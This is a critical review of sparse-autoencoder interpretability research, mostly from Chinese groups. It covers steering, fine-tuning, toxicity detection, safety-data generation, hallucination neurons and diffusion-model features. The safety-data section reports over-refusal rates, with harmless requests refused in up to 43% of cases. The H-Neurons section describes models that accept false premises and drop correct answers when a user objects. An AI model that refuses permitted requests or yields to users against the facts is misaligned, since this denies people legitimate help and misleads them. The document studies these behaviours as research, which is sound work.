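Multilingual models sometimes insert a word or a passage in the wrong language, which researchers call unexpected code-switching. The *Qwen-Scope* report first treats this as a steering problem. Steering changes the residual stream vector h at a layer to

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and a negative α suppresses the feature. In the report's example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their strength on that answer and found a strongly active Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese text. In a second example, the team amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style.

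Two chosen examples don't establish a success rate. The report also doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of writing "answer only in English" or "continue in classical Chinese" in the prompt.

The evidence for using the same features in training is much better. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied switches into Chinese in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They found that the Chinese feature's pre-activation, the encoder's score before the ReLU function, rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese one. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect.

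Large subtractions worked best, but Deng and colleagues were concerned that they would damage the model's other abilities. They also wanted a model that doesn't need outside intervention every time it runs. So they added a term to the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers:

- L_reduce = average over tokens of Σ ReLU(f_s(x) − α_s)
- L = L_cross-entropy + λ L_reduce

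The sum runs over the features of the unwanted language. On text in any other language, f_s(x) is feature s's pre-activation and α_s is its average there. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −2 on French text. If it rises to −0.5 on one token, the penalty is 1.5. If the threshold were zero instead, there would be no penalty until the pre-activation became positive. Using zero worked less well than using the average in most of the tests. In one zero-threshold run, Gemma 2 2B ended up switching into Russian more often than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

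The researchers compared SASFT with two alternatives that need no SAE. One adds reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language, using an algorithm called GRPO. DeepSeek had used this remedy for its R1 model. The other is a token penalty, which directly lowers the probability of tokens from the unwanted language during fine-tuning. These are the percentages of Qwen3 responses with an unwanted switch, for the larger of two training sets:

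| Model and language | Fine-tuning only | With GRPO | With token penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Across five models, three languages and two training sets, SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases and beat the token penalty in all 30. GRPO did better than SASFT in two cases, so Deng and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that SASFT consistently beat it. Those cases were Llama's switches into Korean with the larger training set (0.37% against SASFT's 0.46%) and Qwen3-8B's switches into Russian with the smaller one (0.06% against 0.07%).

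In the larger Qwen model, SASFT reduced switches into Chinese by 31%, slightly more than the 27% reduction from the token penalty. This is probably the most important case for Alibaba.

SASFT had mixed side effects on Qwen3-8B. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.1 points and raised the score on a coding test by 2.4. It also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by 2.9 points, compared with 8.0 for the token penalty. The smaller drop on HellaSwag is a good argument for acting on a feature instead of on individual tokens.

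None of the baselines uses a difference-of-means direction, though the same loss could use the dot product of x and the "Chinese minus other languages" direction in place of f_s(x). If that worked equally well, SASFT's benefit would come from penalising an internal direction, and Alibaba wouldn't need an SAE to find it.

### Training against endless repetition

Some model responses get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. To find features linked to this, the Qwen team collected such responses and compared feature strengths at each repeated token's first and last occurrences. Because the token is the same both times, a large change in a feature's strength probably comes from the repetition rather than the token. These features rose sharply when a loop began and stayed near zero in normal responses. Amplifying them caused repetition in normal samples, and suppressing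 them reduced it in samples prone to looping.

*Qwen-Scope* reports that harmful and harmless repetition share features, though the team had expected them to have separate ones. The same features fired when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options in a multiple-choice task. Applying SASFT's penalty to these features could therefore damage the model's ability to repeat text when it needs to.

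So the team used the features to produce bad examples. Its reinforcement learning method is based on DAPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and ones with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers in a group are good and each gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about repetition because none occurred. Alibaba's version generates one answer in each group with the repetition features amplified. If that answer repeats itself and gets a reward of 0, its advantage is −2.6, and the other seven get +0.4 each.

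An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers had failed. Steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning, and it risked making the text less fluent, which the model might have learned to imitate. Poor fluency does no harm in bad examples, because training makes the model less likely to produce them.

The team tested the method on three Qwen3 models, using about 10,000 held-out prompts to measure repetition. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced repetition only modestly, while the new method brought it down quickly to a very low level in all three. Other abilities changed as follows, with scores in percent:

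| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary RL | RL with SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Maths (MGSM) | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| 8B | Maths (MGSM) | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 30B-A3B | Maths (MGSM) | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| 1.7B | Instructions (IFEval) | 42.3 | 40.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B | Instructions (IFEval) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| 30B-A3B | Instructions (IFEval) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |

The maths gains may come from solutions that used to loop and now reach an answer, though the report doesn't test this. Some IFEval prompts require the model to repeat the request. If the small losses on IFEval are concentrated in those prompts, the training has weakened harmless repetition after all.

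This is one of the more convincing uses in the report, because the SAE changes training in a way that ordinary sampling can't. But repetitive text can also be produced without an SAE, either by a short script that repeats one paragraph of a normal answer twenty times or by a prompt that asks for repetition. Steered answers may be more realistic because the model's own computation produces them, and testing them against scripted ones would show whether that matters.

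### Detecting toxic text

The toxicity classifier is the clearest example of an SAE doing something that a standard method already does. The Qwen team took about 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 per language to choose features and 1,000 for testing. A feature counts as firing on a text if it is active on any token. Its score is

Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean)

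The classifier takes the features with the highest Δ at one layer and labels a text toxic if any of them fires. It has no weights to train. A feature that fires on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, for example, has a Δ of 0.80. If the classifier uses only that feature, those percentages are its detection and false alarm rates.

The *Qwen-Scope* report measures the classifier's success with F1, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of texts it flags that are toxic. The feature in this example would score 0.89. In English, the best layer scored above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a few features brought little benefit.

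The team applied the features chosen on English text to the other languages unchanged. The features worked fairly well for Russian and French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. On a balanced test set, calling every text toxic gives an F1 of 0.67, so that is the baseline for judging scores in the harder languages. The top toxic features also overlapped more between related languages, mostly in the middle layers. The features therefore seem to capture something more general than English swear words, but they are far from universal.

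Picking the best layer by its test score makes the results look slightly better than they would be in practice. The team's solution is to choose the layer that contains the feature with the highest Δ. This method needs no test data and usually picked the best layer or one close to it. Combining the top feature from several layers helped most in the harder languages.

With only 10% of the selection data, about 400 texts per language, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance. The team presents this as a reason to use SAE features instead of training a separate classifier, but it didn't train one on the same data. A linear probe takes seconds to train and can work with small datasets. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that SAE features can detect toxicity, but not that they are preferable to a separate classifier. Their real advantage is that a reviewer can see which feature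 caused an alarm, at which token, and look up other texts that activate it.

### Generating safety training data

The team also looked for safety-related features that its existing training data never activated. It used a language model to classify whether each feature was relevant to safety, based on the feature's description. It then used other models to generate examples for the features that the existing data had not activated, and kept only the examples that activated the intended feature in Qwen3-8B. Safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

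The resulting dataset covered 99.74% of the target features. An example had to activate its target feature to enter the dataset, so this figure shows only that the generator nearly always succeeded within the budget. It would be close to 100% even if the features had nothing to do with safety.

The downstream test is more informative. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus different safety datasets. The *Qwen-Scope* report gives these results in percent:

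| Added safety data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

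The random synthetic data are a good control because they separate the effect of targeting features from the effect of adding synthetic examples. Accuracy is 5.75 points higher with feature-driven data, so targeting seems to help.

All of the improvement comes from harmless requests. Training on the feature-driven examples instead of random synthetic data cut unnecessary refusals from 36% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 20% to 24%. All the reported error rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test with 200 requests of each kind. If so, chance could explain the rise in harmful answers but not the fall in unnecessary refusals. The results don't show that the team met its goal of covering rare kinds of harm that ordinary safety data miss, but they do show that the model became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which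 is valuable in itself.

Alibaba Cloud claims that this approach makes training data about 15 times more efficient. The figure probably comes from comparing 8,000 examples with 120,000. It is unreliable because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of real data. For instance, 40,000 real examples gave lower accuracy than 8,000. Repeating the training a few times at each size would show how much of this is noise.

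### Measuring redundancy in benchmarks

Developers test a model many times during training, and a benchmark with thousands of similar questions wastes computing time. They usually measure redundancy by checking whether a small sample of the questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. The Qwen team did this with Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs of models are in the same order in both. Averaging τ over samples of every size gives the performance-based redundancy score, which is high when even small samples rank models in nearly the same order as the full set.

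That requires running many models on the whole benchmark. The SAE version needs only one model to read the questions. It records which features are active at the last token of each question and calculates

R̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F|

where N is the number of questions, |F| is the number of distinct features that the benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of those features that a random sample of n questions covers. Take a benchmark with three questions that activate features {a, b}, {a, b} and {c}. One question covers 5/9 of the features on average, two cover 8/9, and three cover all of them, so R̂ is (22/9)/3, or about 0.81. If the questions activate {a, b}, {c, d} and {e} instead, it falls to 0.40.

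*Qwen-Scope* reports a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the two scores across 17 benchmarks. The performance-based scores came from 26 checkpoints that differed in training steps and data mixture. With so few benchmarks, a rough 95% range for the correlation is 0.6 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the benchmarks are versions of MMLU.

The number of questions is a simpler predictor that might also work, since both redundancy scores tend to rise with it. A benchmark of 20,000 questions can lose 90% of them and still rank models well, and once its questions have activated most of the features they will, each additional question raises R̂. The team gives examples that size alone can't explain. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, scored as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000 questions, and SuperGPQA scored fairly low despite having 26,529.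 Features therefore probably add some predictive power, but the correlation between size and performance-based redundancy would show how much.

The team also uses features to check whether two benchmarks test the same things. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Across the 28 pairs among eight benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with the similarity of models' scores at 0.68. Models that train longer improve at almost everything, which makes unrelated benchmarks look similar. After the team corrected for this using MMLU scores, the correlation rose to 0.76.

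The team concludes that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That is reasonable for ranking models during development, but 37% of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH, and nobody has checked whether those features matter. The natural baseline would be text embeddings, which represent each question as a vector based on its meaning and are commonly used to find similar questions without running a panel of models.

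### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

Alibaba published Qwen-Scope after two well-known studies had found that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at some of the same tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models and for detecting concepts in them. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-of-means directions were among the best for detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

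The other study is closer to Alibaba's toxicity classifier. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of data not seen in training. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and it included tests with few labels, where the Qwen team claims an advantage.

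These results make it likely that a linear probe would match or beat Qwen-Scope's toxicity rule, but they are not conclusive because the models, SAEs and datasets differ. Even if a probe performs better, an SAE rule is easier to inspect. Neither study tested the training methods, so the results provide little evidence about them.

One reply is that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output. A feature that fires on text about the sea may do very little to make the model write about the sea. Removing features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. The *Qwen-Scope* report cites this paper, but the method it describes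 for selecting steering features compares how strongly they fire on two sets of texts, which measures their response to input. The repetition experiments are better in this respect because the team also checked that its features changed the output.

A second reply is that the criticism is partly right. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that an SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. If a developer already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe or a difference-of-means direction can use them directly. By this standard, toxicity and Chinese text are poor uses of an SAE. Searching for gaps in safety data is a better use, because no one could have labelled the missing concepts in advance. The benchmark analysis is also a better use for the same reason.

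Using SAEs for discovery requires a reliable dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists feature splitting and instability between random seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. Fudan's two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model also didn't fully match. A list of "missing" safety features may therefore depend partly on which SAE produced it. Alibaba could train a second SAE on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the layer it used for the safety data, and check whether the same gaps appear.

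The strongest evidence from 2026 in favour of SAEs comes from the Alibaba team that developed the methods being tested. SASFT, which appeared at ICLR that year, outperformed the token penalty, a method without an SAE, in every comparison between the two. The feature-driven safety data also outperformed the same amount of random synthetic data.

The Qwen team also argues that a developer can train an SAE once and reuse it for steering, data and evaluation, whereas each probe serves one purpose. The SAE does need training only once, but most of the uses still need their own examples: text in several languages for SASFT, looping responses for the repetition method, and labelled toxic and clean text for the classifier. The same examples would be enough to calculate a difference-of-means direction, so Alibaba could compare the two methods for these three uses with very little extra work.

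## Feature and circuit studies by other Chinese groups

Fudan and Alibaba both built large suites of SAEs. Researchers at Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and Jilin University have run smaller studies, each on one kind of behaviour. Some use a few newly trained SAEs, one reuses Fudan's, and two use ordinary neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks instead.

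### How a model recalls a fact

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for connections between transformer components. They thought it was too simple to look for facts in individual MLP neurons, as the knowledge-neuron studies of 2022 had done. All but one of them are at Zhejiang University, and the other is at the National University of Singapore.

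They treated GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. For a prompt such as "The official language of France is", they cut one edge at a time by replacing what it carries with zeros, and gave the edge this score:

S(e) = log p(answer, full graph) − log p(answer, graph without e)

If cutting an edge lowers the probability of "French" from 0.40 to 0.38, the score is 0.05. If it lowers it to 0.10, the score is 1.39. The researchers permanently removed every edge that scored below a threshold, and the remaining edges formed the knowledge circuit. This method tests connections one at a time, which the Fudan group had tried to avoid in its Othello study.

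The circuits kept less than 10% of the graph. On the facts used to build them, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new facts of the same kind, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. The average hides large differences between the 14 kinds of knowledge tested, of which five improved, five stayed the same and four got worse:

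| New facts | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital of a country | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits improve on some tests because they leave out noise from other components. The first row could have another explanation. A circuit that raised the scores of a few widely spoken languages whenever the prompt named a country would often place the right one in its top ten, even if it held no information about which language is spoken where. Counting only the top-ranked answer would help distinguish between these explanations. Zeroing an edge is also a rough test, because the later components may never receive a zero in normal use and could fail for that reason alone.

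The circuits reveal more about how facts move. "Mover" heads carry information from the subject ("France") to the last token, and "relation" heads attend to the words that specify what is being asked. When GPT-2 gave a false answer, the circuit either lacked an effective mover head or had one that picked up the wrong information. The study covers only facts that a model already knows. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) points out this limitation and follows knowledge circuits through further pre-training.

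### Steering with Fudan's features

Some of the same Zhejiang researchers, with one co-author at Tencent and one at NUS, later used Llama Scope and Gemma Scope to control what a model writes (*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), starts from the difference-of-means direction between two sets of examples. This direction also captures incidental differences between the sets, and STA uses an SAE to remove some of them.

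STA keeps a feature only if wanted and unwanted answers differ greatly in both the feature's average strength and the share of answers that activate it. If the goal is politeness, a feature that averages 2.0 on polite answers and 0.5 on rude ones, and activates on 90% and 30% of them, passes both tests. A feature that activates only on the 6% of polite answers that happen to mention weddings, and on no rude ones, might still average 1.5 and 0, but STA drops it because the difference in share is too small. The steering vector is the sum of the remaining features' decoder directions, each multiplied by that feature's difference in average strength, plus the decoder's offset.

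This study includes the comparison with a simpler method that most of Alibaba's applications lack. The team scaled the two vectors to equal length and applied them to three models, which became safer with either one. The safety column below averages two tests, and the maths column shows accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent:

| Model | Steering | Safety | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.1 | 44.0 |
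| | Difference of means | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| | STA | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | None | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| | Difference of means | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| | STA | 83.5 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | None | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| | Difference of means | 95.1 | 75.2 |
| | STA | 97.6 | 71.7 |

STA scores 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than the difference of means on safety, but 3.5 to 5.0 points lower on maths. Its smallest safety gain and largest maths loss both occur on Llama with Fudan's SAE. The researchers call the side effects minor, but their general-ability average combines two percentages with a fluency score of about 4 or 5, which makes any drop look smaller. A fairer comparison would weaken the STA vector until both methods reduced maths scores equally, and then compare safety.

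The study also shows that a safety score is not enough by itself. At extreme steering strengths, the score on one test rose from a base of 70% to 100% because the model had started to produce harmless repetitive text. The team reports that STA had only a limited effect on personality traits and doesn't know why.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), all at Tsinghua University, looked for individual neurons that indicate a hallucination, which is a plausible but false answer. They studied six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

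They sampled ten answers to each question in a trivia dataset and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it writes by the length of the MLP block's whole output to measure the neuron's share of that output. They then trained a linear classifier to predict false answers from these shares, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons", which make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

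On new trivia questions, these classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception that isn't mentioned in the paper's text. Its classifier scored 43.1% on invented things, worse than both guessing and the 50.6% for random neurons. Random neurons are also an easy baseline, since most of them have nothing to do with factual accuracy, and a linear probe on the residual stream would be harder to beat.

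To test causation, the Tsinghua team multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant, for example by accepting a question's false premise or giving up a correct answer when the user objected. The team concludes that H-Neurons drive a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one symptom of it. It also found that the classifiers still worked on the base models, which had no chat training, and that fine-tuning had changed these neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Both findings suggest that developers should look for the causes of hallucination in pre-training.

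Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), of Trakya University in Turkey and a London children's hospital, tested the result independently in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version. Detection held up on all three of their question sets, though it was weak on one.

Their more important finding is that the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and a classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. An L1 penalty is 1 whether the weight is all on one neuron or split evenly (0.5 + 0.5), so small quirks in the data can determine which neuron gets picked. An L2 penalty is lower for an even split (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5) than for putting all the weight on one neuron (1² = 1), so it leads the classifier to use both. Of the 22 H-Neurons that Cavus and colleagues checked, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute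 value with a neuron outside the chosen set. On each question set, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons also ranked among the top neurons under an L2 penalty. A developer who edits only the chosen neurons may therefore leave close substitutes in place.

The causal evidence in this replication is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Accuracy on trivia questions was 49.6% with the neurons untouched, 47.2% with them switched off and 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers switched off. They take the significant drop as confirmation of causal control, but if H-Neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%, and the medical model got worse with either change. This looks more like general disruption. The replication measured accuracy, not compliance, so it does not settle the Tsinghua team's main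 causal claim.

### What happens when a model reasons

DeepSeek's distilled R1 models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but a user can make them skip it by leaving the reasoning section empty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two modes on the same maths problems. Three of its authors are at Jilin University and one is at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

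The researchers trained two Top-k SAEs on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one for the reasoning mode and one for the direct mode, with 65,536 features and K lowered from 200 to 20. They examined the 20 features with the greatest total activation in each mode. In reasoning mode, one feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. In direct mode, the leading feature accounted for 37 on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. The researchers conclude that the reasoning mode uses a stable set of features while the direct mode adapts to the problem.

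I would not put much weight on this contrast.

The two SAEs learned separate dictionaries from different data, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes, so their feature strengths are not on a common scale. The top-100 count also exaggerates small differences. In the reasoning mode, the leading feature had an activation of about 75 and the next about 53, so the first would fill most of any list of the strongest activations even if both were always active.

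To test causation, the researchers weakened or removed the three most active features while the model was reasoning. The mathematical formatting got worse each time, and suppressing one of the three made the model write longer and more repetitive text. They infer that reasoning and formatting depend on overlapping features. That may be right, but removing features this strong could disrupt a model's writing whatever they represent. Suppressing equally strong features that have no apparent connection to reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

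In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model use one of five reasoning strategies at a chosen moment. The strategies include backtracking and checking a result in a different way. The authors list USTC, Zhongguancun Academy and Tsinghua as affiliations, and two list none.

Their method first narrows down 65,536 features to a few dozen by estimating which words each feature makes more likely:

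L = W_decᵀ U

The matrix U converts a residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each row of L lists one feature's effect on those scores. A feature passes if its ten most promoted tokens include at least two keywords for the strategy, which for backtracking might be words like "wait" and "mistake". The researchers then steer with each remaining feature on 50 sample responses and choose the one that works best. This method selects features for their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues had proposed to remedy poor SAE steering.

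The main score is the share of cases in which language-model judges thought the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. These are the averages over five strategies and two models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Competition maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of the keywords | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Insert a written instruction | 0.43 | 0.51 |
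| Difference-of-means direction | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

This is one of the clearest examples in the Chinese work of an SAE outperforming simpler steering methods. Fang and colleagues also report that steering models away from mistaken lines of reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

What the features represent is less clear, because the SAEs are on the models' last layer. If the steering vector enters after that layer, no attention or MLP block ever processes it. The new scores are then

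Uᵀ(x + αd) = Uᵀx + αUᵀd

apart from a rescaling in the final normalisation step. The second term is a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for every token in the vocabulary. In that case, the first row of the table boosts a short list of keywords, while the SAE adjusts the whole vocabulary at once and does it better. A model that has just written "wait" will often go on to check its work, so the control can be real even if the feature represents only a style of writing.

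Tests by Ma and colleagues on R1-Distill-Llama-8B also pointed to vocabulary instead of reasoning. Repeating the USTC experiment in a middle layer would show whether steering can also change the computation that comes before the words.

### Sparse autoencoders for diffusion language models

The language models discussed so far all write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. In each pass it predicts every missing token, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest again. It might fill in "France" and "capital" first and "Paris" two passes later. Since attention runs in both directions, a word can depend on words that come after it. In training, a random share t of each text's tokens is hidden, and the model learns to restore the hidden tokens. The loss includes only those tokens and is weighted by 1/t, so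 that texts with few hidden tokens still matter.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes its SAEs as the first interpretability framework of this kind for diffusion language models. The ICLR 2026 website lists the paper. Bingqing Jiang, Lingpeng Kong and Difan Zou are at the University of Hong Kong, Yu Wan and Baosong Yang are at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and the first author, Xu Wang, lists both affiliations. Wan also leads Qwen-Scope.

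The team trained Top-k SAEs with about 16,000 features on six layers each of Dream-7B, which Kong helped to develop, and LLaDA-8B. The activation vector represents a known word at a visible token but contains the model's prediction of a missing word at a blank, so the team trained a separate set of SAEs on each kind of position.

Their most surprising result was that inserting a very sparse SAE into an early layer improved the predictions of both diffusion models. Inserting an SAE normally makes predictions worse, which gives a positive Delta LM loss, but here it was negative. The effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that the team used for comparison.

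One possible cause, which the researchers don't establish, is that an early layer's vectors at blank positions contain little useful information and a lot of noise, which a reconstruction from a few features leaves out. The result also makes Delta LM loss harder to use. For ordinary models, a value near zero suggests that the SAE has kept what the model needs. A negative value means that the SAE has improved the model by changing what it computes, so the SAE is no more faithful to the model than one that does equal damage.

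Steering also works differently, because the model revisits the whole text in every pass. The team added a feature's direction in each of 30 passes and scored the result as

S = C + 0.3P

C is the improvement in how well the text expresses the feature's concept, and P is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model. The scores for Dream and Qwen were:

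| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, SAE for blanks | Dream, SAE for visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues say that steering often works better in diffusion language models than in autoregressive ones, especially in deep layers. They used the same range of steering strengths for both, but steering had 30 chances to change each word in Dream, a diffusion model, and only one in Qwen, an autoregressive model. The advantage may come from this repetition rather than from better features. Steering Dream in a single pass would distinguish between these explanations.

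The researchers also used the features to study the order in which Dream fills in blanks. On 800 GSM8K problems, Dream solved 8% when it filled in blanks randomly, and 56% and 59% with two orders that started with its highest-confidence predictions. In the two better orders, features at blank positions changed more in early passes and then settled, and deep-layer features kept changing after a word was fixed. The team calls these changes a potentially useful signal of performance, but that remains a guess because the study compared only three orders.

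In the last experiment, SAEs trained on Dream's base version worked almost as well on its chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself, except in the deepest layer tested. Fudan had found that an SAE trained on the base version of Llama at layer 15 can be reused after chat training. Dream's results suggest that such reuse works at most layers but should be checked near the output.

### Explaining outputs by interactions between inputs

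Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explains neural networks by studying which combinations of input words, or parts of an image, change the output together. The group does not use a dictionary of features and mostly does not look inside the networks.

Let N be the set of inputs and v(T) the network's output when only the inputs in T are present and baseline values replace the rest. The interaction of a set S is

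I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

This quantity is known as the Harsanyi dividend, from game theory. For two inputs a and b, it is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), or what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members. Suppose a network rates how positive a review is, and the review contains the words "not" and "bad":

| Words present | Output | Interaction of exactly these words |
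|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 3.5 |

Each word has a negative effect on its own, but their interaction is strongly positive, so the network has learned something about the phrase. The interactions add up to 1, the network's output for the full text. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) gives the general rule that the interactions sum to the network's output for the full input minus its output for an empty input.

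The group describes each interaction as an AND relationship, because it takes effect only when all its inputs are present. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) lists properties that support this description. For instance, if a function's output rises by c only when every input in T is present, then I(T) = c and every other interaction is zero. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same definition to study how networks learn interactions.

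The sum is exact for any function, including an untrained network, so its exactness is not evidence that the interactions are concepts. Sparsity is a testable claim, because a text of ten words has 1,024 possible interactions and most of them could be large. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove that a small number of interactions is usually enough to closely approximate the output of a well-trained network. A second testable claim is that interactions recur. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that earlier experiments found the same interactions in different samples of a category and in different networks. The paper also notes that concepts have no accepted formal definition, and uses the interaction as a simplified definition.

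Interactions depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every masked version of a text have identical interactions, even if one uses attention and the other a Mamba state. The method therefore can't locate a computation or identify the steps that produce it, and falls outside mechanistic interpretability as most SAE researchers understand it. SAE researchers make claims about directions inside the network, which they can test by steering. Unlike an SAE, however, the interaction method needs no training and leaves no reconstruction error.

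Both methods depend on choices by the researcher. An SAE's features change with its width and random seed. Interactions change with the baseline used to replace a missing word and with what counts as one input. Grouping words into larger inputs is hard to avoid, because 30 words have more than a billion subsets. In one experiment on 3D shapes, researchers treated each meaningful part of an object as a single input, which builds some human concepts into the explanation.

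### Other Chinese developers

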